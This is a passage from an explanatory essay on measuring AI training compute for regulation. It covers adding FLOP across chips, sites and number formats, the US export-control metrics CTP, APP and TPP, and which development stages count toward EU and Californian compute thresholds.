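Specialised models can also beat larger general ones at the task they specialise in. Gupta and colleagues compared how well two models mark out the object in a picture that a phrase describes. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 out of 100, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. The comparison concerns parameters, not training compute, and PaliGemma can do many other things. But the result supports their argument that a small model with the right data can be more capable than a larger one in a narrow and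 possibly dangerous field.

Danger is even harder to compare than ability. A protein model might help someone design a toxin but can't write a convincing fraudulent email, while many language models can write the email but can't help design the toxin. President Biden's executive order set the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than for other models. That reflected a judgement about risk, because comparing the models' losses could not have produced it.

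A developer can also train one model on both kinds of data. Suppose a run uses 9 × 10^25 operations on ordinary text and 2 × 10^25 on protein sequences. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the Californian threshold, although neither part does alone. As with the summed clock rates of a G4 and a Pentium, the addition is correct, but the total doesn't measure how good the model is with either kind of data.

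Current laws mostly don't require the comparison, because their thresholds apply only to general-purpose models in Europe and foundation models in the American states. A model that produces only protein sequences would probably fall outside both sets of rules even if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP.

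## Can computing power be added up across chips and sites?

Every large training run uses thousands of chips, so its operation total is a sum. Whether that sum is valid depends on which quantities the developer adds together. Suppose a developer has two clusters of 1,000 H100s each, and each cluster could perform 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP in a day at the 16-bit peak rate. If one cluster runs at 40% utilisation and the other at 20%, they actually perform 3.4 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP that day.

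The chips executed 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP in total. This sum is valid whether the clusters are in the same building or on different continents.

Adding the peak rates and multiplying by the time gives 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, over three times as much. Like a cumulative clock rate, this figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that every chip runs at its peak rate the whole time.

A correct total of executed operations can still mislead as a measure of how much training a model received, because operations from different settings may not contribute equally. If one cluster trained with 4-bit numbers, each of its operations contributed only about two-thirds as much as a 16-bit one. The same problem arises if the clusters trained separate copies of the model and combined them only occasionally, or worked on different stages of its development.

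### What peak rates leave out

Steps that must run in order limit the gain from thousands of chips, just as they do with two cores. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup from dividing a job among n chips when a share s of the running time can't be divided:

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Suppose s is a thousandth. The job then runs about 500 times as fast on 1,000 chips as on one, and about 909 times as fast on 10,000 chips. No number of chips can make it more than 1,000 times as fast. The job takes the same number of operations each time, but the 10,000 chips are idle about 91% of the time.

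Developers partly avoid this by giving larger clusters larger jobs, which reduces the share of the work that can't be divided. When Meta doubled the cluster for Llama 3.1 405B from 8,192 to 16,384 chips, it kept the amount of text per update the same, so each chip had less to do between exchanges of data. Utilisation fell only from 43% to 41%, so twice as many chips did 1.91 times as much arithmetic per second.

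Most of the gap between peak and achieved rates also exists in smaller clusters. Korthikanti and colleagues' best result was 54% of peak on 2,240 chips, and Epoch AI takes 30–50% as typical of large runs. One cause is the speed of memory. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so it has to perform about 295 operations for every byte it reads to reach its peak rate.

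In training, the chip can come fairly close to its peak rate because it uses each parameter for many tokens after reading it once. It reaches much less of that rate when generating a single text. For each new token, it reads every 2-byte parameter and performs only two operations with it, or one per byte. Memory then limits the chip to about 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, which is 0.3% of its peak rate. Generating hundreds of texts at once raises the rate, because the chip can use each parameter it reads for all of them.

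Chips also wait for each other. In ordinary training, each chip or group of chips processes different text, and after every step they average the changes they have calculated for the parameters. Each step therefore takes as long as the slowest chip needs, and a single failure can stop all of them.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) models how much time very large clusters would lose to failures if each chip had one interruption a year. A job on 150,000 chips would be interrupted every 3.5 minutes, and a job on 2.4 million chips every 13 seconds. Even with software that quickly resumes the job on the remaining chips, the smaller cluster would spend 88% of its time on useful work and the larger one only 40%, so 16 times as many chips would do about seven times as much work.

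The assumed failure rate may be too high. The Llama run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every five chip-years if it used 16,384 chips throughout. At that rate, Google's figures imply that 2.4 million chips would spend 70–80% of their time on useful work.

The losses compound. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from Ai2, a research institute that trains open models, describes a pyramid of measures. Availability, the share of time in which the hardware is healthy, is at the bottom, and occupancy, the share of available time in which jobs are using the hardware, is above it. A cluster with 95% availability, 90% occupancy and 40% utilisation performs about 34% of the operations that its summed peak rates imply.

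### The American limit on clusters

President Biden's 2023 executive order measured clusters by the sum of their chips' peak rates. It required owners to report any cluster with a "theoretical maximum" of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. The rule covered only clusters whose machines were in a single data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

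The order didn't specify a number format, so the number of H100s needed to reach the limit depends on which peak rate one uses. The last column of the table shows how long a cluster of that size would take to perform 10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation.

| H100 peak rate used | Trillion operations per second | Chips needed to reach 10^20 | Days to perform 10^26 FLOP at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
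| 16-bit | 989 | 101,000 | 29 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 50,500 | 58 |
| 8-bit, including skipped multiplications | 3,958 | 25,300 | 116 |

The 8-bit rate without skipped multiplications is probably the best reading. Developers do train models with 8-bit numbers, so 50,500 H100s do have that theoretical maximum. The order referred to capacity "for training AI", and the highest rate depends on a pattern of zeros that training generally can't use. But an owner who took the largest figure from the data sheet would have reported a cluster of 25,300 chips.

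Adding peak rates makes more sense for limiting capacity than for totalling the compute of a finished run, because a regulator may want to know the most that a cluster could do. The order also required a fast network within one data centre, which excluded groups of machines that would lose the most time to communication. It did not treat two distant data centres as one cluster, even if their combined peak rate exceeded 10^20.

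The same figure, 10^20 FLOP/s, appears in proposals for international limits on AI. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite it as an example of a limit on cluster capacity. They acknowledge that memory and the connections between chips affect how much of this capacity a developer can use. They consider these factors too complex and variable for the main trigger, but useful for secondary checks. That is reasonable for a first screening, as long as nobody mistakes a cluster's theoretical capacity for the amount of training it has done.

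### Converting mixed chips into H100s

Simply counting a company's chips would give an old chip the same weight as a new one, so analysts often convert them into "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The rates exclude any speedup from skipping multiplications by zero. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

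Converting chips to H100 equivalents sometimes requires guesses. Huawei hasn't published an 8-bit rate for its Ascend 910C chip, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes it is about twice the 16-bit rate. That makes a 910C worth about 0.8 H100s at either precision. But the assumed rate is for integers, which developers rarely use to train large models, while the H100 reaches its 8-bit rate with floating-point numbers too. The 0.8 figure may therefore overstate the 910C's capacity for 8-bit training.

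With these conversions, researchers can state very large totals as a single number. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. Researchers also use summed performance to rank countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about three-quarters of the performance of AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. The choice of number format is unlikely to reverse that order because the gap is so wide.

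The choice of number format can matter more for companies with fleets of similar size. Epoch AI used to compare chips at 16 bits, as You and Owen (2024) did in *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips*. It now uses 8 bits because it understands that leading companies widely use 8-bit formats for training and running models. It notes that the choice usually makes little difference, since most chips run twice as fast with half as many bits.

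Nvidia's Rubin may be an exception. A forum reply by Vladimir_Nesov states that it is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The H100 is only twice as fast at 8 bits, so if the reply is right, each Rubin counts for 2.2 times as many H100s at 8 bits as at 16. For example, if a Rubin equals four H100s at 16 bits, it equals 8.8 at 8 bits. A company with 200,000 Rubins would then have the equivalent of 800,000 H100s at 16 bits and 1.76 million at 8 bits. It would rank behind a company with a million H100s at 16 bits, but ahead of it at 8 bits.

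Multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits doesn't always remove the difference between precisions. An H100 scores about 15,800 at both 8 and 16 bits, the figure given in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of future AI development. But a Rubin would score 2.2 times as high at 8 bits as at 16.

Number formats also affect comparisons between countries when one side has chips that support 4-bit arithmetic and the other doesn't. The American think tank IFP estimated that unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200, which lacks 4-bit support, would reduce the US advantage over China in computing power to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide partly because it is unclear how widely developers will adopt 4-bit numbers.

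Treaty proposals use H100-equivalents too. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed the enforcement measures in eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. They write that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, which they equate with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This conversion starts from electric power, so it doesn't depend on precision. A limit in FLOP/s would have to specify the precision, because 10,000 H100s have a combined peak rate of about 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2 × 10^19 at 8 bits. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so 10 megawatts of them would be more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

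Even with an agreed number format, a ratio of peak rates leaves out memory and communication. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) presents an index for Epoch AI that includes both when comparing how well chips perform inference (running finished models). Li later applied the index to the world's chips in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Capacity for inference by AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while the sum of 8-bit peak rates had grown 2.6-fold.

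*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some chip designs do more computation with each piece of data they load, so comparing their FLOP/s with those of ordinary GPUs is "comparing different units of work". This is a good objection to adding peak rates, because a chip that needs less data per operation can run closer to its peak. The objection is weaker against adding the operations actually executed, since a multiplication gives the same result however efficiently the chip fetched the numbers.

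### Adding up a company's chip-hours

A company can also add up how long its chips ran. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose what share of their computing goes to research on more capable models, to serving customers and to other uses. These disclosures are meant to let outsiders verify any promise to slow down.

Under the proposal, a company logs the chip type and chip-hours for every job. It converts the hours into a single unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and adds them up by type of work. It estimates idle computing separately, including spare chips, downtime and new machines that haven't started work. The company publishes its conversion ratios along with the results, and an independent auditor checks them. Larsen and Dean (2026) call the weighted unit "quality-adjusted GPU-hours" in their blog version of the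 proposal.

Suppose a company uses 1,000 chip-hours on H100s, 1,500 on Amazon's Trainium2 chips and 1,000 on TPUv7s. Epoch AI counts 1.5 Trainium2s as one H100 and one TPUv7 as 2.3 H100s. The weighted total is 1,000 + 1,000 + 2,300 = 4,300 H100-equivalent hours. The TPUs account for 53% of that total but only 29% of the unweighted chip-hours.

This method counts the capacity a job occupies, so a job at 20% utilisation counts as much as one at 40% on the same chips. That suits Dean and Larsen's purpose, because an inefficient research job keeps the chips from serving customers just as an efficient one does. The same figure would be a poor estimate of training compute, which depends on each job's utilisation.

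The choice of conversion ratio could change the disclosed shares considerably. A company might use Rubins for research and H100s for customers, with the same total 16-bit peak rate in each group. Research would then take 50% of the computing by the 16-bit ratio and 69% by the 8-bit ratio. Dean and Larsen believe that thorough auditing could limit the error in disclosures to about 6%. For comparisons between companies to be that precise, the companies would also need to agree on the ratios. Publishing the ratios would at least let outsiders recalculate the shares.

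### Training across distant sites

Slow connections between data centres change how developers train models. A model with 12 billion parameters takes up 24 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so sending one full set of changes over a link of 2 to 5 gigabits per second would take roughly 40 to 100 seconds. If the sites exchanged changes after every step, as chips in one cluster do, they would spend most of their time waiting.

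Google researchers developed DiLoCo ("Distributed Low-Communication" training) to reduce these exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different text for many steps, then sends the changes in its parameters since the last exchange. The software averages these changes, updates a shared model and sends it back to every site. Each update also carries over part of the direction of earlier updates, which gives better results than averaging the copies alone.

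Copies of a model that train separately become different, so averaging them may lose some of what each has learned. Charles, Teston and colleagues measured the loss of quality in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters both in the ordinary way and with one to eight copies that exchanged changes every 30 steps. For each model size, both methods used the same number of tokens and therefore about the same number of operations.

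With eight copies, the 2.4-billion-parameter model reached a prediction loss of 2.351, compared with 2.326 for ordinary training. Ordinary training of a 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 2.460 with 29% as much compute. Interpolating between the two ordinary runs suggests that ordinary training would reach 2.351 with about 80% of the larger run's operations, so an operation in the eight-copy run was worth about 0.80 of an ordinary one. The table gives the change in loss for three model sizes, with the estimated value of an operation in brackets.

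| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | +0.3% (0.96) | +1.1% (0.82) | +2.3% (0.64) |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% (0.96) | +0.5% (0.90) | +1.3% (0.75) |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% (1.03) | +0.3% (0.95) | +1.1% (0.80) |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks with the size of the model. At 2.4 billion parameters, training with two copies did slightly better than ordinary training. Charles and colleagues also trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, and DiLoCo again beat ordinary training, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

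The gain comes from DiLoCo's periodic extra update, not from splitting. With a single copy, which involves no splitting, DiLoCo still reduced the loss of the 2.4-billion-parameter model by 0.4%. Two copies did about 0.3% worse than one, so splitting raises the loss, but by less than the extra update lowers it.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that, at equal FLOP, DiLoCo's final results worsen with more sites or longer gaps between exchanges. The paper proposes a different way of combining the sites' copies of the model. In a test on a model with 178 million parameters, this method held up better as the number of copies increased.

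*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google also used a newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model matched one trained in a single data centre on standard language tests, and training needed 236 times less bandwidth than the ordinary method. Training across a small number of sites therefore seems to lose little learning per operation. Even the worst value in the table, 0.64, is an error of only a factor of 1.6, less than half the G4's 3.6-fold advantage per clock tick.

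Decoupled DiLoCo also lets sites with different chips train at different speeds, and it doesn't give every site's work equal weight. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the weight of each site's changes is

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps).

Suppose two sites each take ten steps between exchanges, but one processes 2 million tokens and the other 1 million. The first site has performed twice as many operations, and its changes get four times the weight. If a site responds too late, the software leaves it out of that round, and the next shared update can overwrite the changes it made in the meantime. The site's operations still belong in a count of all the operations the chips executed, even though they may have contributed nothing to the finished model.

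## How did export controls put unlike computers on one scale?

Export officials had to compare unlike computers decades before the AI laws. A foreign buyer could order one very fast processor, a cabinet of slower ones or a roomful of linked office machines. The United States wanted to require an export license for any of these powerful enough to help design weapons, so officials needed a single scale for all of them. Since 1991 they have used three formulas, which differ in how much weight they give operations on shorter numbers and in how they count processors that work together.

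### Composite Theoretical Performance

Exporters used the first formula, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), from August 1991 to April 2006. It was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US control list, gives the calculation in an edition from about 2001.

The exporter first works out how many operations per second each arithmetic unit in the computer could perform. For floating-point numbers this is the rate of additions or of multiplications, whichever is faster. For a unit that handles only integers, it is a third of the rate of additions. The exporter then multiplies the rate by a factor for word length, the number of bits in each number:

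word-length factor = 1/3 + bits ÷ 96

A 64-bit operation therefore counts as 1, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as a half.

Finally, the exporter adds up the units, counting the fastest in full and multiplying each of the others by a coefficient. For units that share memory, the coefficient is 0.75. For units that have separate memories and exchange data over special channels, it is 0.75 for the 2nd to 32nd units, 0.60 for the 33rd to 64th, 0.45 for the 65th to 256th and 0.30 beyond that. Channels slower than 20 megabytes per second usually lower the coefficient further. The exporter doesn't add together computers connected only by an ordinary local network.

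The table applies these rules to units that each perform a billion 64-bit operations per second, or 1,000 MTOPS.

| Machine | Simple sum (MTOPS) | CTP (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two units that share memory | 2,000 | 1,750 |
| 1,000 units linked by fast channels | 1,000,000 | 353,000 |
| 1,000 one-unit computers on an office network | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

CTP was thus a more careful measure than the sum of a dual-core chip's clock rates, which is double the rate of one core. Its falling coefficients roughly approximate Amdahl's law, but they are the same for every program.

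### Why the United States replaced it

The government had to keep raising the limit above which a computer needed a licence. The limit was 260 MTOPS until 1998 and then 2,000, according to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It was 6,500 in *Category 4* and had reached 190,000 by 2006, about 730 times what it had been eight years earlier.

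Officials sometimes forgot to update related figures when they raised the main limit. One clause exempted sales of computers below 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress, but by 2006 every computer that needed a licence was too fast to qualify.

Raising the limits couldn't correct how CTP ranked machines. The fastest scientific computers of the period used vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, while ordinary processors handle one number or a few at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) states that CTP significantly overstated the performance of systems built from ordinary processors relative to vector supercomputers.

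One cause was the word-length factor. By then ordinary chips had multimedia instructions that performed several short operations at once. Suppose a chip can do either one 64-bit floating-point operation per clock tick or two 32-bit ones. The 64-bit operation scores 1, and the two 32-bit operations score 2 × 2/3 = 1.33. The formula takes the higher score, so the chip's rating rises by a third even though it is no faster at 64-bit work. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that counting short operations could overstate a machine's scientific capability by up to a factor of two.

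Clusters of ordinary machines were a second problem. A buyer could import servers that each scored below the limit and connect them with standard network equipment. The formula did not account for such connections. By 2006, Chinese clusters of this kind were on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so controls on comparable machines could no longer keep that much computing power out of China.

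CTP had also become hard to calculate. Exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design details, and even then experts disagreed about the right answer, so CTP figures were no longer repeatable or comparable across computers.

Starting in 1999, people proposed several alternatives, from counting processors to formulas that included memory speed and the speed of connections between processors. The bureau rejected them all because they were hard to define or needed even more confidential data. In 2004 the Departments of Defense and Energy compared benchmark tests and the government's own computing needs, and the government settled on a simpler formula. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, adopted the formula in December 2005.

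### Adjusted Peak Performance

The new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit rate)

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other processor. The result is measured in "weighted teraflops" (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The 0.9 reflects how much of their peak rate vector machines reached on the programs officials cared about. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the 0.3 a rough approximation of how other machines performed relative to vector machines.

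The practitioner's guide includes several worked examples. A 2.6 GHz AMD Opteron processor performs two 64-bit operations per tick, or 5.2 billion FLOP/s, and scores 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 of them scores 1.6 WT, about twice the new limit of 0.75 WT. If the same 1,024 processors are in 256 four-processor servers on an Ethernet network, the score is that of one server, 0.00624 WT. The two systems have the same combined peak rate, but their scores differ by a factor of 256.

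That difference probably overstates the effect of the network. The bureau left out commodity clusters partly because it couldn't stop anyone from buying the parts. APP therefore reflected which machines were worth controlling as well as how fast they were.

The guide's example of a vector computer, the Cray X1E, scores 0.0163 WT per processor. About 47 of these processors exceed the limit, compared with 481 Opterons in an XT3. Each X1E processor has about 3.5 times the Opteron's peak rate, and the weights triple that advantage.

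A fixed ratio of three can't be right for every program. A National Academies report notes that a supercomputer's vector and scalar speeds may differ by a factor of 5 to 100, so its overall speed depends on how much of a program can run in each mode. The report also calls for better measures than operations per second alone. The practitioner's guide acknowledges that tuning the software can double the speed of some programs, and that no simple formula can account for this.

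The bureau accepted that inaccuracy because it wanted a score that exporters could calculate easily from public data, without running any software, and that the government could audit. APP is still in use. AMD (2026) publishes APP values for its server processors, while Intel has continued to list CTP scores for customers in countries that require them.

Regulators still had to raise limits under the new formula. In 2006, the control on know-how for designing or making computers began at 0.04 WT. By 2023, it began at 24 WT, 600 times as high.

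APP is also unsuitable for AI chips. It ignores the 16-bit and shorter operations that developers use for most training, and a chip that can't do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero however fast it is.

### Total Processing Performance

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China and needed a measure that included operations on numbers with few bits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) multiplied a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits per operation. A chip needed a licence if the result was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

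Exporters complained that they could calculate the product in several ways. The 2022 text defined an operation's bit length as that of its longest input or output. Chips commonly add up the results of 8-bit multiplications in 32-bit numbers, so a literal reader could count an 8-bit operation as 32 bits and get a product four times as large as intended.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced this with a more precise formula and named the result Total Processing Performance (TPP):

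TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits

The 2 follows the convention of counting two operations per step. Only the numbers being multiplied determine the bit length. The exporter uses the peak rate without any gain from skipping zeros, and if formats give different scores, the highest counts.

An H100 can perform about 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers and 989.5 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is

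2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800 at 16 bits, and

2 × 989.5 × 8 ≈ 15,800 at 8 bits.

Both scores are more than three times the limit of 4,800. With CTP's word-length factor, the 8-bit score would have been about 1.7 times the 16-bit one, because as word length shrinks, that factor falls more slowly than chips speed up.

The next table shows how much one operation counts under each measure, relative to a 64-bit operation.

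| Bits | CTP | APP | TPP | Training thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.0625 | 1 |

On chips such as Nvidia's GB300, which score higher at 4 bits than at 16, the higher score is the legal TPP.

### Designing chips to fit the rule

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so a manufacturer could avoid it by lowering either figure. Nvidia's A100 has a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule narrowly covered it. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 but transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second. It also made a similar version of the H100, the H800, which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3.

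Under the 2022 rule, a one-third cut in transfer rate took a chip from fully controlled to exempt, whereas CTP had handled slow connections more gradually, by lowering a coefficient. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that some chips the rule did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. The bureau dropped the transfer-rate test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control.

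That change alone would have left another way round the rule, which was to buy a larger number of smaller chips. The bureau therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only the parts of the chip made with modern, non-planar transistors. The strictest category covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covers somewhat weaker or less dense chips, which exporters could sell to China after notifying the bureau. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

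Suppose a manufacturer could cut an H100, which has an area of about 814 square millimetres, into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but its density would still be about 19, so it would remain in the strictest category. If the H100 were cut into ten, each chip would have a TPP of about 1,580 and fall outside both categories. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips to get the same computing power, and communication between them would probably slow the computation somewhat.

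A manufacturer could also spread less performance over a large chip. The rule exempts a chip with a TPP below 2,400 and a density below 3.2. Nvidia's H20 meets both conditions, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9. Its TPP is only 15% of the H100's, but it generates a single text more quickly because it has faster memory, which TPP doesn't measure.

### The rule in late 2026

US export rules still use TPP. Companies applying for a licence to export AI hardware must add up the TPP of every chip in the shipment, according to a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026. A thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million. Like other sums of peak rates, the total doesn't account for how the buyer will connect the chips.

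The latest change, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns who uses the chips in data centres that rent out computing power over the internet. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips need a licence if the data centre provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers.

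The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that a company that can't import restricted chips may still be able to rent them in a third country. Controls based on a chip's rating and destination don't prevent this, because the chip never enters the restricted country.

### What carries over to training thresholds

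An export formula should discount for poor connections because it rates a machine before anyone has used it, but a training total should not, since it counts work already done. The thousand networked computers in the CTP example score as one because officials assumed they would work together poorly. If those computers complete a training run, all their operations count toward the total, even if slow connections made each one somewhat less useful.

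Weighting by bit length also suits chips better than training runs. A chip's 8-bit and 16-bit rates describe the same hardware, so its rating shouldn't depend on which format the buyer will choose. In a training run, the developer has already chosen. The two runs on 20,000 H100s had equal bit-weighted totals, although the 8-bit run would probably produce the better model.

The case for updating export limits applies only partly to training thresholds. Officials raised the CTP limit largely because it makes little sense to restrict machines that anyone can buy elsewhere. A training threshold is meant to identify models that may be dangerous, and a model doesn't become safer because more companies can afford to train one like it. The European threshold is partly an exception, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

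APP's fixed weights made sense for weapons simulations on the supercomputers of 2006, but not for AI chips that compute mostly at 16 bits or fewer. If a law on training compute gave mixture-of-experts models a fixed weight, new designs could make that weight wrong too.

The definitions in the 2023 rule would be easier to reuse. They count a multiply-and-add step as two operations, exclude skipped multiplications, and apply to both integers and floating-point numbers. The AI Act and the American training laws leave at least one of these points open. Lawmakers could copy all three definitions without weighting operations by bits.

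## Which stages of development belong in one model's total?

Anyone totalling a model's training compute has to decide which of the operations already performed belong to that model. Companies rarely build a model in a single run. After pretraining, the first large run on text, they may add continued pretraining on newer or more specialised text, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Other models often contribute too. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from text generated by a larger "teacher". Developers also merge models by averaging their parameters, and they abandon many experiments.

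### What the rules count

The table compares the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act with California's SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces.

| Stage | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Included | Included |
| Continued pretraining | Included | Included if it is a "material modification" |
| Fine-tuning | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | Included, with the text the model generates for it | Included |
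| Generating synthetic data | Included unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher | Developers may leave it out | Not mentioned |
| Training the models that go into a merger | Included | Not mentioned |
| Discarded experiments | Developers may leave them out if only people learned from them | Not mentioned |
| Testing the model | Developers may leave it out | Not mentioned |

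Under SB 53, the total "shall include" the stages the act lists. That wording doesn't exclude other stages, so it is unclear whether they count.

The Commission uses two different totals. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, developers count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, at which a model usually counts as general-purpose, they count only compute that directly contributed to changing the parameters. Generating text probably falls outside the narrower total, so one model can have two correct totals.

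The Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after pretraining starts as work on the same model, even after release. If a developer releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the model passes the threshold. A developer might dispute this, because Recital 111 of the AI Act mentions only activities "prior to deployment".

The guidelines don't address double counting when models are merged. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, trains two copies of it further with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, and averages their parameters. The chips performed 9 × 10^24 FLOP in total, but adding the two copies' totals gives 1.5 × 10^25 because it counts the pretraining twice.

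### A run that lands on the threshold

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. A teacher model with 400 billion active parameters generated 2 trillion of those tokens. In reinforcement learning, the developer's model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and then trains on them. Generating takes two operations per parameter per token instead of the six that training takes, because it needs no backward pass.

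| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Writing solutions | 2 × 100 billion × 5 trillion | 1 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Training on them | 6 × 100 billion × 5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 |
| Writing the teacher's text | 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.16 × 10^25 |

Without the teacher's text, the total is exactly 10^25, so the model is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The presumption applies only above that figure, and counting the teacher's text brings the total above it.

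If the developer published the 2 trillion tokens, the total would apparently fall back to 10^25, although the model would be the same. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

The amount of text the developer discards can matter even more. The Commission counts discarded samples because the developer needed them to select the good ones. If the teacher model generated ten tokens for every one the developer kept, generating all the text took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold by itself.

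Reinforcement learning often uses a separate reward model to score the attempts. The Commission exempts the compute for training it but doesn't mention the compute for running it. If a reward model with 100 billion parameters reads all 5 trillion tokens, that takes another 10^24 FLOP. The scores help the model improve, so the Commission's general rule suggests including the compute used to produce them.

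Most of these additions are smaller than the 30% error that the Commission accepts in an estimate, but that margin is for uncertainty and wouldn't justify leaving out a stage that the developer knows about.

### Should a student's total include its teacher's training?

Suppose the teacher in the example was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission lets the student's developer leave this compute out of the student's total. Including it would raise the total from 1.16 × 10^25 to about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

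The case for including it is that part of the student's ability came from the teacher. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. If the student in the example saved that much, it would match a model trained without a teacher on 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the two totals. The saving may be smaller here because the teacher wrote only a fifth of the pretraining text.

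Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that a company could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it off the market and sell only the student. They suggest regulating every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for models that reuse others. The factor of ten is the upper end of their estimates, whereas a saving of 60% corresponds to a factor of only 2.5. Some of the evidence for the factor of ten is about how much smaller students are than their teachers, which doesn't show that the students are equally capable.

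Current law may already cover an unreleased teacher model. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service the company provides. Using the teacher to write a product's training text might qualify. In California, a company that doesn't release the teacher could still be a frontier developer, because that status depends on training a model rather than releasing one.

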